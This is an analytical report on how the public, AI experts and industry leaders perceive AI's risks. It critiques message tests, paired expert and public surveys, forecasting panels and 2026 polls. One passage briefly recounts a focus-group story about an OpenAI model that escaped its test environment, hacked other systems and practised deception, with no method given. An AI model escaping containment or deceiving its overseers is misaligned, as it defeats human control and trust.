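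Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Several wanted to draw attention to AI's risks. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at the University of Örebro, hoped to make the public and politicians aware of the dangers. James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about existential risk, was willing to do a lot to persuade even one person to take AI's risks more seriously.

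Most of those interviewed saw a wide gap between AI and the public's understanding of it. Chuck Anderson of Colorado State University partly blamed the popular press for spreading misconceptions about what AI can do and for a "lack of consideration of potential harm". Three years later, Huang complained of nearly the opposite, that people had heard far too much about harm. The 37 contributors are a small group who chose to reply, and all but one had signed a letter urging caution, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Still, some of them thought the public was worrying too little, or about the wrong things.

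By 2025 some campaigners had concluded that warnings of extinction were the wrong way to reach people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made this case in November in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to push for AI regulation. They argue that the pause letter and later warnings made headlines but didn't create a mass movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

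Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. And they engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is easier with a child's chatbot than with a superintelligent machine.

They then tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second-to-last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

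This method ranks messages well but doesn't show whether any of them works. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling. Each question adds one choice of each kind, so the scores of all 18 messages must sum to zero. Even if every message would have persuaded people to sign a petition, some would still have scored below zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme", but their test supports only the weaker claim that it is less effective than jobs or children. Testing whether it is effective at all would require a comparison group that sees no message, and preferably a real petition.

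The test also does not measure fear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. By those figures, people worry about all three to a similar degree, and the themes differ in how far they move people to act. A company leader who cited the paper as proof that the public does not fear AI catastrophe would be misreading it.

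A more recent test complicates the advice to avoid the subject. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a research firm, ran focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions to a script. The July script defended concern about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

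Engagious publishes no figures, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not explain the whole effect. Still, if people mainly reject these messages because they are reminded of death, a vivid example should have made them more resistant. The result fits better with the idea that catastrophe had seemed too remote to be plausible. It also suggests that the assumption may hold only until something frightening happens. In the July groups, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to persuade people to worry about it.

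### Talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI safety research accept that warnings of extinction get attention, but object that they draw it away from fraud, bias and other harms AI already causes. The pause letter set off an argument about whether it focused on the right issues, and some of its signatories had doubts. "Doomsday is not upon us," Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec. He wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" first.

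Vardi was saying what people should work on. The further claim about the public is that hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. This could be true if people's concern is limited, but a frightening story about AI could equally make them more worried about all of its harms. Researchers have now tested this by showing some people news about catastrophe, showing others something else, and asking both groups about present harms.

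Extinction risk could also crowd out other AI issues in institutions without doing so among the public. A parliamentary committee that spends months on extinction risk has less time for welfare algorithms, whatever voters think. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether the public is distracted, and the two need different evidence.

Sacks's argument and these critics' argument both depend on talk of catastrophe having a strong effect on the public, while Trippenbach and colleagues say the effect is weak. They could all be right only in the rather specific case where warnings of extinction make people uneasy about AI and distract them from other harms, but don't move them to act.

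### Distrust of companies and government

Amodei offered another explanation in a post on X on 15 August 2026. He was replying to a critic who, Fortune (2026) reports, had blamed his statements for turning the public against AI. Amodei agreed that opinion was negative but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people have for decades suspected companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In the extract posted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, Amodei doubted that a marketing campaign would help, since most people think the promise that AI will cure cancer is deceptive, and wrote that what will work is "actually curing cancer".

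Amodei's explanation gives people more credit than the idea that their fears come from films. It also fits a survey by the communications firm Edelman, in which two thirds of low-income Americans, and nearly half of those with high incomes, expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. But the explanation suits Amodei, because it shifts the blame from his warnings to history. Old distrust and new warnings could both contribute to the fear. If distrust matters as much as he says, it should predict fear of AI even among people who have heard the same warnings and know the same amount about the technology.

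At Davos in January 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned that AI would lose the "social permission" to use so much energy unless it did something useful for people. Many opponents of data centres make a similar argument about their electricity bills.

Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, cited figures on public fear of AI, which is unusual for a politician. In June 2026 she told a conference that a clear majority of the public expected AI to reduce jobs more than it created or enhanced them, and that only one in ten young people thought its benefits would be shared fairly. She admitted that some jobs were at risk and said ministers had to take these worries seriously, because otherwise people would be "far more reluctant to adopt AI" (Kendall 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). She described the public's fears more accurately than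 Kyle had, but her aim was much the same as his.

### Interests and selective quotation

Nearly all of these statements serve the interests of the people who made them. Huang sells more chips if companies adopt AI quickly, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) notes that his good relations with the Trump administration coincided with permission to resume some chip exports to China. Sacks wanted to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and that is easier to justify if donors created the demand for those laws. Axios also points out that making AI sound powerful, even dangerous, can win over investors, and Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, has called chief executives' warnings "part fundraising". But Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern.

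When speakers have a motive for making a statement, it may be true but is a poor guide to what they believe. Admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Altman, for example, has said that AI is unpopular, and Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their promises.

Reporters also choose what to quote. Under the headline *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) quotes a line from Zuckerberg's essay saying he is surprised that the discourse is "so filled with doom". In the essay itself, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that sentence is about people who develop AI, not the public. Wilkins also writes that executives think they can win trust with "a little razzle-dazzle", nine days after Amodei had rejected that idea. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits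 AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports Amodei's complaint that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. Reporters probably don't quote leaders whose views of public opinion are accurate but unremarkable.

A chief executive's view of the public may differ from the staff's. The people who write a chatbot's instructions or decide which risks to test for rarely give interviews, and those who speak up may disagree with the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he announced his departure in February 2026 that he had felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". People may also sign public statements they largely disagree with. Vardi signed the pause letter but told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" of it.

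## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

Surveys that measure the gap between expert and public opinion show how wrong experts would be if they assumed that the public agreed with them. Where the two groups do agree, that assumption is correct. These surveys can't show whether a minister or a chief executive has misjudged the public.

### Pew's paired survey

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. To find experts, Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and invited those who lived in the United States. Pew weighted the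 adults' answers to match the population, but it could not do the same for the experts because it had no reliable figures on the make-up of the AI profession. The expert percentages therefore describe only those who replied.

| Answer | Experts | Public | Opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 |
| It will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
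| It will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% | +48 |
| It will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% | +40 |
| It will be good for elections | 11% | 9% | +2 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | −25 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | −31 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |
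| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 |

Experts and the public disagree most about AI's benefits. Their worries are much more alike, except about jobs and human connection. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts were more pessimistic about elections, with 61% expecting AI to do harm, compared with 50% of the public.

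While 17% of adults thought AI would be good for the country, 35% thought it would be bad, 33% expected good and bad in equal measure, and 16% were unsure. Most of those who did not give a positive answer were therefore mixed or unsure rather than negative.

Even about jobs, experts and the public agree more than their answers on total employment suggest. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 73% of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% of each expected fewer for journalists. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). A third of the experts thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs, and another 19% expected more jobs, so many of them presumably expect new work to replace what is lost, though that is less comforting to the people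 whose jobs disappear. Experts also had less reason to worry about themselves, since 76% expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 24% of the public.

One question, on whether AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, came close to asking about catastrophe. Among adults, 35% thought such harm was extremely or very likely and 18% called it unlikely, compared with 20% and 46% of experts. But respondents had to decide for themselves what "major harm" meant, and it could cover anything from a wave of fraud to extinction.

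The overall gap is partly due to which experts answered the survey. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. The figure for all experts was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of them were men. If half had been women with the same views, the expert figure would have been about 50% and the gap 33 points instead of 39, which is still large.

### How often Americans interact with AI

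Pew asked the experts one question about the public, which was how often people in the United States interact with AI. In *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 79% of experts answered almost constantly or several times a day. When adults were asked about their own interactions, 27% gave one of those answers. EMARKETER, in *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*, took this as evidence that experts overestimate how much people use AI.

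That may be unfair to the experts. People can report only the AI they notice, and few think of a social media feed or a bank's fraud check as AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites an earlier Pew study, which found that only a small share of Americans could identify the uses of AI in everyday situations. The experts could therefore have been right about people's behaviour, while the public undercounted its own use of AI. But if respondents took "AI" to mean chatbots, the experts were far off, since only a third of adults had ever used one. The results don't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

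The 79% is the share of experts who said that Americans in general interact with AI several times a day or more. None of them estimated how many Americans would say this about themselves, so the difference between 79% and 27% is not a perception error of 52 points. Among the public, 27% said they interact with AI several times a day or more, 30% said about once a day or several times a week, and 43% said less often. The median adult is therefore in the middle group, and an expert who wanted to predict that person's answer should have chosen it. Most of the experts chose a higher frequency, but Pew had asked them how often people interact with AI, not how often people would say they do. A true second-order question would be, "What percentage of American adults would say that they interact with AI several times a day or more?"

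### Old data in the 2026 AI Index

Pew's results drew attention again in April 2026, when Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published its annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The report's opinion chapter includes a section on what Americans and experts expect AI to do to society. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) called the gap between the people building AI and everyone else the report's most striking finding, and said that expert and public opinion "point in opposite directions" on nearly every dimension.

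Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, points out that the figures behind this gap come from Pew's 2024 survey. They were about a year and a half old, and a single survey can't show that a gap is widening. On two of the subjects Pew covered, elections and news, few experts or members of the public expected AI to do any good.

To show a widening gap, researchers would have to survey both groups at least twice, and Pew has repeated its survey only with the public. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and was 51% in 2024. The public's expectations don't seem to have changed much since then. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*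 reports a newer Pew figure of 16%, compared with 17% in 2024. If the gap on that question has grown, it is probably because experts have become more hopeful, but the 2024 data cannot show whether they have.

### How people weigh benefits and risks

Pew's questions show that experts are more positive about AI than the public, but not how people weigh particular risks and benefits when forming an overall opinion. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany tried to find this out in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 according to the abstract) and 119 academics who work on AI.

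The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, from teaching students to destroying humanity. Each participant saw a random 15 and rated how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the academics saw more benefit than the public (15 against −5) and less risk (19 against 35). Both groups' average overall rating was negative, at −4 for the academics and −20 for the public. The differences between the groups are more informative than the negative averages, which mean little because the list includes many unpleasant futures.

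Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a method for finding the equation that best fits a set of data, to predict each person's overall rating from the other two:

value = *a* + *b* × benefit − *c* × risk

Here *b* is the weight on benefit, *c* is the weight on risk, and *a* is the value a person would give if both ratings were zero.

| Group | *a* | *b* | *c* | *c* / *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
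| Public | −3.6 | 0.703 | 0.361 | 0.51 |
| Academics | −10.1 | 0.623 | 0.195 | 0.31 |

For the public, a point of risk counted about half as much as a point of benefit, and for the academics about a third as much.

Take the scenario in which AI decides on medical treatments. The public rated its benefit at 5.8 and its risk at 45.9, and the academics rated them at 55.1 and 12.8. The equations give:

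Public: −3.6 + 0.703 × 5.8 − 0.361 × 45.9 = −16.1

Academics: −10.1 + 0.623 × 55.1 − 0.195 × 12.8 = +21.7

The groups' actual ratings were −15.1 and +38.5. The academics' equation is off by 17 points, partly because it describes people's averages over many scenarios and partly because only about 25 academics would have rated this scenario.

Nearly all of the gap in overall value between the academics and the public comes from the public expecting AI to be riskier and less useful. The academics also put less weight on risk, but this explains little of the gap because they start from a lower baseline, and the two roughly cancel out. With the academics' equation, the public's average risk and benefit ratings over all 71 scenarios would give a value of −20.1, close to the public's actual value of −19.7. For AI doctors, the public's ratings give −15.4 with the academics' equation, almost the same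 as with the public's own.

The difference in weights also depends on the method. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues repeat the analysis, treating scenarios instead of people as the unit of analysis. The ratio of risk to benefit is then 0.71 for the public and 0.61 for the academics, so the two groups look much more alike.

On individual scenarios, the academics thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (57 against 46), and the two groups rated the risk about equally. But the academics were roughly neutral about this outcome (+3), while the public disliked it (−34). The academics were also much more inclined to expect AI to favour certain groups of people (67 against 13). The public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI (+18), while the academics leaned against it (−24). The public also rated losing control of AI as a greater personal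 risk than mass job losses, though less likely to happen. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that most people worry about jobs rather than existential risk, though rating a listed scenario isn't the same as naming it unprompted.

The sample of academics was weak. The researchers contacted about 450 people through their own networks and conference lists and asked them to pass the survey on. Most participants worked in Germany. When they rated their own knowledge of AI, 62 of the 119 chose "basic" or "well-informed", so fewer than half would have called themselves experts. The data are also old. The final version of the paper, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared in April 2026, but Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the answers date from early 2023, just after the first wave of excitement about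 ChatGPT.

An average for "the public" also combines people who have little in common. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans to sort people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. Their method, latent class analysis, looks for groups whose members give similar patterns of answers. They found five:

- The negative see more risk than benefit.
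- The ambivalent see a lot of both.
- The tepid see slightly more benefit than risk.
- The ambiguous see a moderate amount of both.
- The indifferent see little of either.

A single question about whether AI is good or bad on balance can't distinguish people who are ambivalent from people who are indifferent. In Pew's survey, 38% of both experts and the public said that they were equally concerned and excited about AI. The experts who gave this answer could have strong hopes and strong fears, while many of the public could have hardly any of either. A company that wanted to reassure people would have to address the fears of those who are ambivalent, but those who are indifferent may have no fears to address.

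### Interviews with AI's most influential people

These surveys provide little information about the people who run AI companies. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) used *Time* magazine's existing interviews with people on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which includes 43 chief executives and founders. Three of the researchers marked the hopes and fears in the interviews. The team also built a website where 330 Americans from an online survey platform entered their own hopes and fears. The sample matched the country by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

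According to the abstract, "The public fears AI getting out of control", while the leaders emphasise regulation. The claim about the public could mean that participants mentioned losing control more often than any other fear, or only that they mentioned it more often than the leaders did.

As a made-up example, suppose 20% of the public and 5% of leaders mentioned losing control of AI, while half of each group mentioned jobs. The two groups would differ on loss of control, but jobs would still be the public's most common fear. An executive who read only a one-line summary of this result could easily think that losing control of AI was ordinary Americans' main fear, and a perception gap could start this way.

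The comparison with the leaders has its own problems. *Time*'s reporters tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a politician who had worked on an AI law would naturally talk about regulation. Regulation is also a remedy, and someone who calls for it may be just as afraid of losing control as the participants were. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the leaders seem to be drawing attention away from an alleged interest in making money. That might be true of some of them, but we can't infer a motive from a count of hopes and fears. The more useful finding is that leaders who were academics, younger or not billionaires had views closer to the public's.

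### Asking for forecasts

Fears about AI are partly predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks for those predictions directly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel recruits prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult.

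The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question much like Pew's about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect. The gap between experts and the public was about 16 points, compared with 39 in Pew's survey.

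The two groups of experts gave almost the same answer, so nearly all of the difference comes from the public. This is more likely due to the sample than to a change in opinion, since Pew's newer figure of 16% suggests that Americans haven't become more positive about AI in the meantime. The panel's public members are mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the country, but weighting can't correct for their greater interest in answering questions about AI. The answer options may also have differed. The institute's public sample is still useful for following the same people over time, but Pew's is a much better guide to how many Americans are hopeful about AI.

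About two thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters. In Pew's 2024 survey, by contrast, the public was 20 points more worried than experts about losing human connection. The surveys worded their questions differently, so the results don't prove that experts have changed their minds, but it would be unwise to keep assuming that they are unconcerned.

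The panel also offers some evidence on whether the groups are moving apart. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, its members rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap therefore grew slightly, from 0.68 to 0.81, though the scale measures only the size of the impact and not whether it would be good or bad.

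The next round, in May and June 2026, reversed the usual pattern, in which the public is more worried than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives each group's median estimate of the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's estimate was 35%, the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. On Pew's question about "major harm", the public had been more worried than the experts. One reason for the difference may be that the institute defined the event. Fifty deaths is a fairly low threshold for a technology used in power grids and hospitals, and forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Experts can think such an event is likely and still expect AI to be good for the country.

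The public in this panel seems to expect AI to have smaller effects, good or bad, than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth round, all three groups expected fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly, but the public expected a smaller difference than the experts did. This pattern may not hold outside the panel, since the German public gave higher odds than academics did to several of the most dramatic scenarios.

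Some of the panel's questions are also about what other people believe, though those people are experts rather than the public. In the eighth round, panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people) exists. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this type after a blogger explained the error, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute could use the same format to ask its experts what the public fears.

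Experts and the public agreed most closely in their forecasts of the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts. Forecasts differed far more within each group than between groups.

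This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected AI to be good for the economy, unless the two surveys measured different things, which they probably did. A warehouse worker can expect healthy economic growth and also expect not to benefit from it. The economists themselves expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly.

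Economists and the public also disagreed about policy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported retraining as well as the broader measures. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* makes a distinction that may help here, between concerns that evidence can settle, such as AI's effect on employment, and more basic views that are harder to change. If economists and the public already roughly agree on growth, better forecasts won't do much to settle whether the government should guarantee jobs.

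### Who counts as an expert

These surveys used very different definitions of an expert. *Time*'s editors counted people as experts if they were influential. *What governs attitudes towards AI* compared 3,524 American adults with 425 technology workers who were taking an online master's degree in computer science. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to rank AI's dangers, and nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies developing the most advanced AI. People who study AI's risks for a living are likely to take them more seriously than the average conference speaker does.

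Experts can be more worried than the public, depending on which experts a survey includes. In October 2023, Elon University in North Carolina polled 1,021 Americans about AI's effects by 2040, and its Imagining the Digital Future Center put similar questions to 328 technology experts from around the world. The experts were more worried on most subjects. 70% of them expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be mostly negative, against 37% of the public, and 79% expected the same for privacy, against 66%. The public was more worried about employment, by 55% to 43%, but this 12-point gap was smaller than the 31-point gap in concern about job losses in Pew's survey.

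The public's figures on jobs are almost identical in the two surveys (55% and 56%), so the difference is between the two groups of experts. The questions were not the same, and neither group of experts was a representative sample. Still, the Elon experts would tell an official that the public worries too little about inequality, while Pew's would say it worries too much about jobs.

Within Pew's sample, experts' answers also varied by where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Among those at private companies, 39% said the same. An academic who assumed that the public distrusts AI companies as much as her colleagues do would be about right, but a company employee who assumed this would underestimate the public's distrust by 20 points.

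## Polls of what Americans fear

In late 2026 most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, and most were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. The survival figures come from September, which was an unusual month. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and that Amodei had called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Musk and Altman endorsed the call.

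### The September polls

Landymore was reporting on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. "Terrified" overstates these results, which measure how likely people thought that outcome was, not how they felt about it. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is more accurate.

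*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The question can't show that, because it measured how many people chose each answer, not how much more one worried them than the other. People who found both equally frightening still had to pick one.

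CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for stopping seems to depend on what other answers a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

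The AP-NORC poll, conducted from 24 to 28 September, asked how important people considered various goals for government policy. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten rated human control of AI and the protection of workers "extremely" or "very" important. Most people gave the same ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. These answers are weak evidence of fear, because people can call a goal very important without worrying about it. Most would presumably say this about keeping drinking water safe, including people who never worry about their own tap water.

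The September polls also bear on Amodei's claim that the industry's problem is a lack of trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But only 26% of Politico's respondents thought those leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt. Many Americans apparently distrust AI executives but still take their warnings seriously, perhaps because calling a product a danger to humanity seems like an odd way to advertise it.

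### The evidence for each fear

Earlier in 2026, a March poll by Quinnipiac covered more everyday worries. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general and 30% feared that it would make their own jobs obsolete. The British survey of 2023 had a similar gap between jobs in general and people's own jobs. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,397 adults in the Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Opponents' main reasons were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

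Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about a long list of fears, most of them unrelated to AI. It published its 2026 results on 20 October but collected the data in the spring, before the September warnings. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

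The table sorts these results by subject and labels each one by what people were asked to do. They said how worried or afraid they were ("concern"), chose between worries ("priority"), predicted what would happen ("expectation"), or rated how important an aim was for the government ("policy goal").

| Fear | Answer | Result | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 71% | Expectation | Pew Research Center (2026), June |
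| Jobs | AI will make my own job obsolete | 30% | Concern | Quinnipiac, March, in Government Technology |
| Jobs | Protecting workers is extremely or very important | About 80% | Policy goal | AP-NORC, September, in Ortutay and Sanders |
| Loss of human control | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous agents worry me more than human misuse | 33% | Priority | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
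| Loss of human control | Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important | About 80% | Policy goal | AP-NORC, September, in Ortutay and Sanders |
| Misuse by people | Human misuse worries me more than autonomous agents | 52% | Priority | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Misinformation | AI will harm the political process (a broader fear) | Third of all fears | Concern | Chapman, spring, in Marketplace |
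| Electricity and environment | I oppose an AI data centre in my community | 65% | Opposition | Quinnipiac, March, in Texas Scorecard |
| Electricity and environment | AI will hurt the environment | Just below 18th of all fears | Concern | Chapman, spring, in Marketplace |
| Children | No headline figure | – | – | – |

The percentages can't be used to rank the fears, because the pollsters asked different questions. Concern about human survival was reported by 73% of respondents, and 71% expected fewer jobs, but a person can expect job losses without minding them much.

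Even a question that makes people choose one concern ranks only the concerns on its list. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early 2026 in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. Electricity had two places on the list, so its apparently large lead might have been different if the pollster had also split job loss into "my job" and "other people's jobs".

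The gap on children matters because some campaigners consider them one of the most persuasive subjects. Messages about children ranked second, after jobs, in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who uses AI to prepare her lessons, told Ortutay and Sanders that her great worry was protecting children and teenagers. Neither the test nor her comment shows how many Americans share that worry. Pew's 2024 survey covers misinformation more directly than Chapman's does, and found that 66% of the public was highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI.

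### What has changed since 2021

Only a repeated question can show a trend, and comparing similar questions can be badly misleading. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September, which looks like no change. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers about the pace. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC, which looks like a fall of ten points. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found 71% in May. Depending on which two of these polls are compared, worry can appear to be rising, falling or steady.

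Pew has the longest series of polls. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or an equal mixture of both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports these percentages for people who said they were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
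|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the December survey, so many Americans probably first heard of it in those eight months. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, using the phrase "computer programs" and giving an example. That doesn't explain the jump, because the 2022 figure, which used the current wording, was almost the same as the 2021 figure.

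The overall figure has hardly moved since 2023. McClain and Park write that Americans have become increasingly worried "over the years", which is true of the five years as a whole but not of the last three. Within that steady average, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among younger adults has received far more attention.

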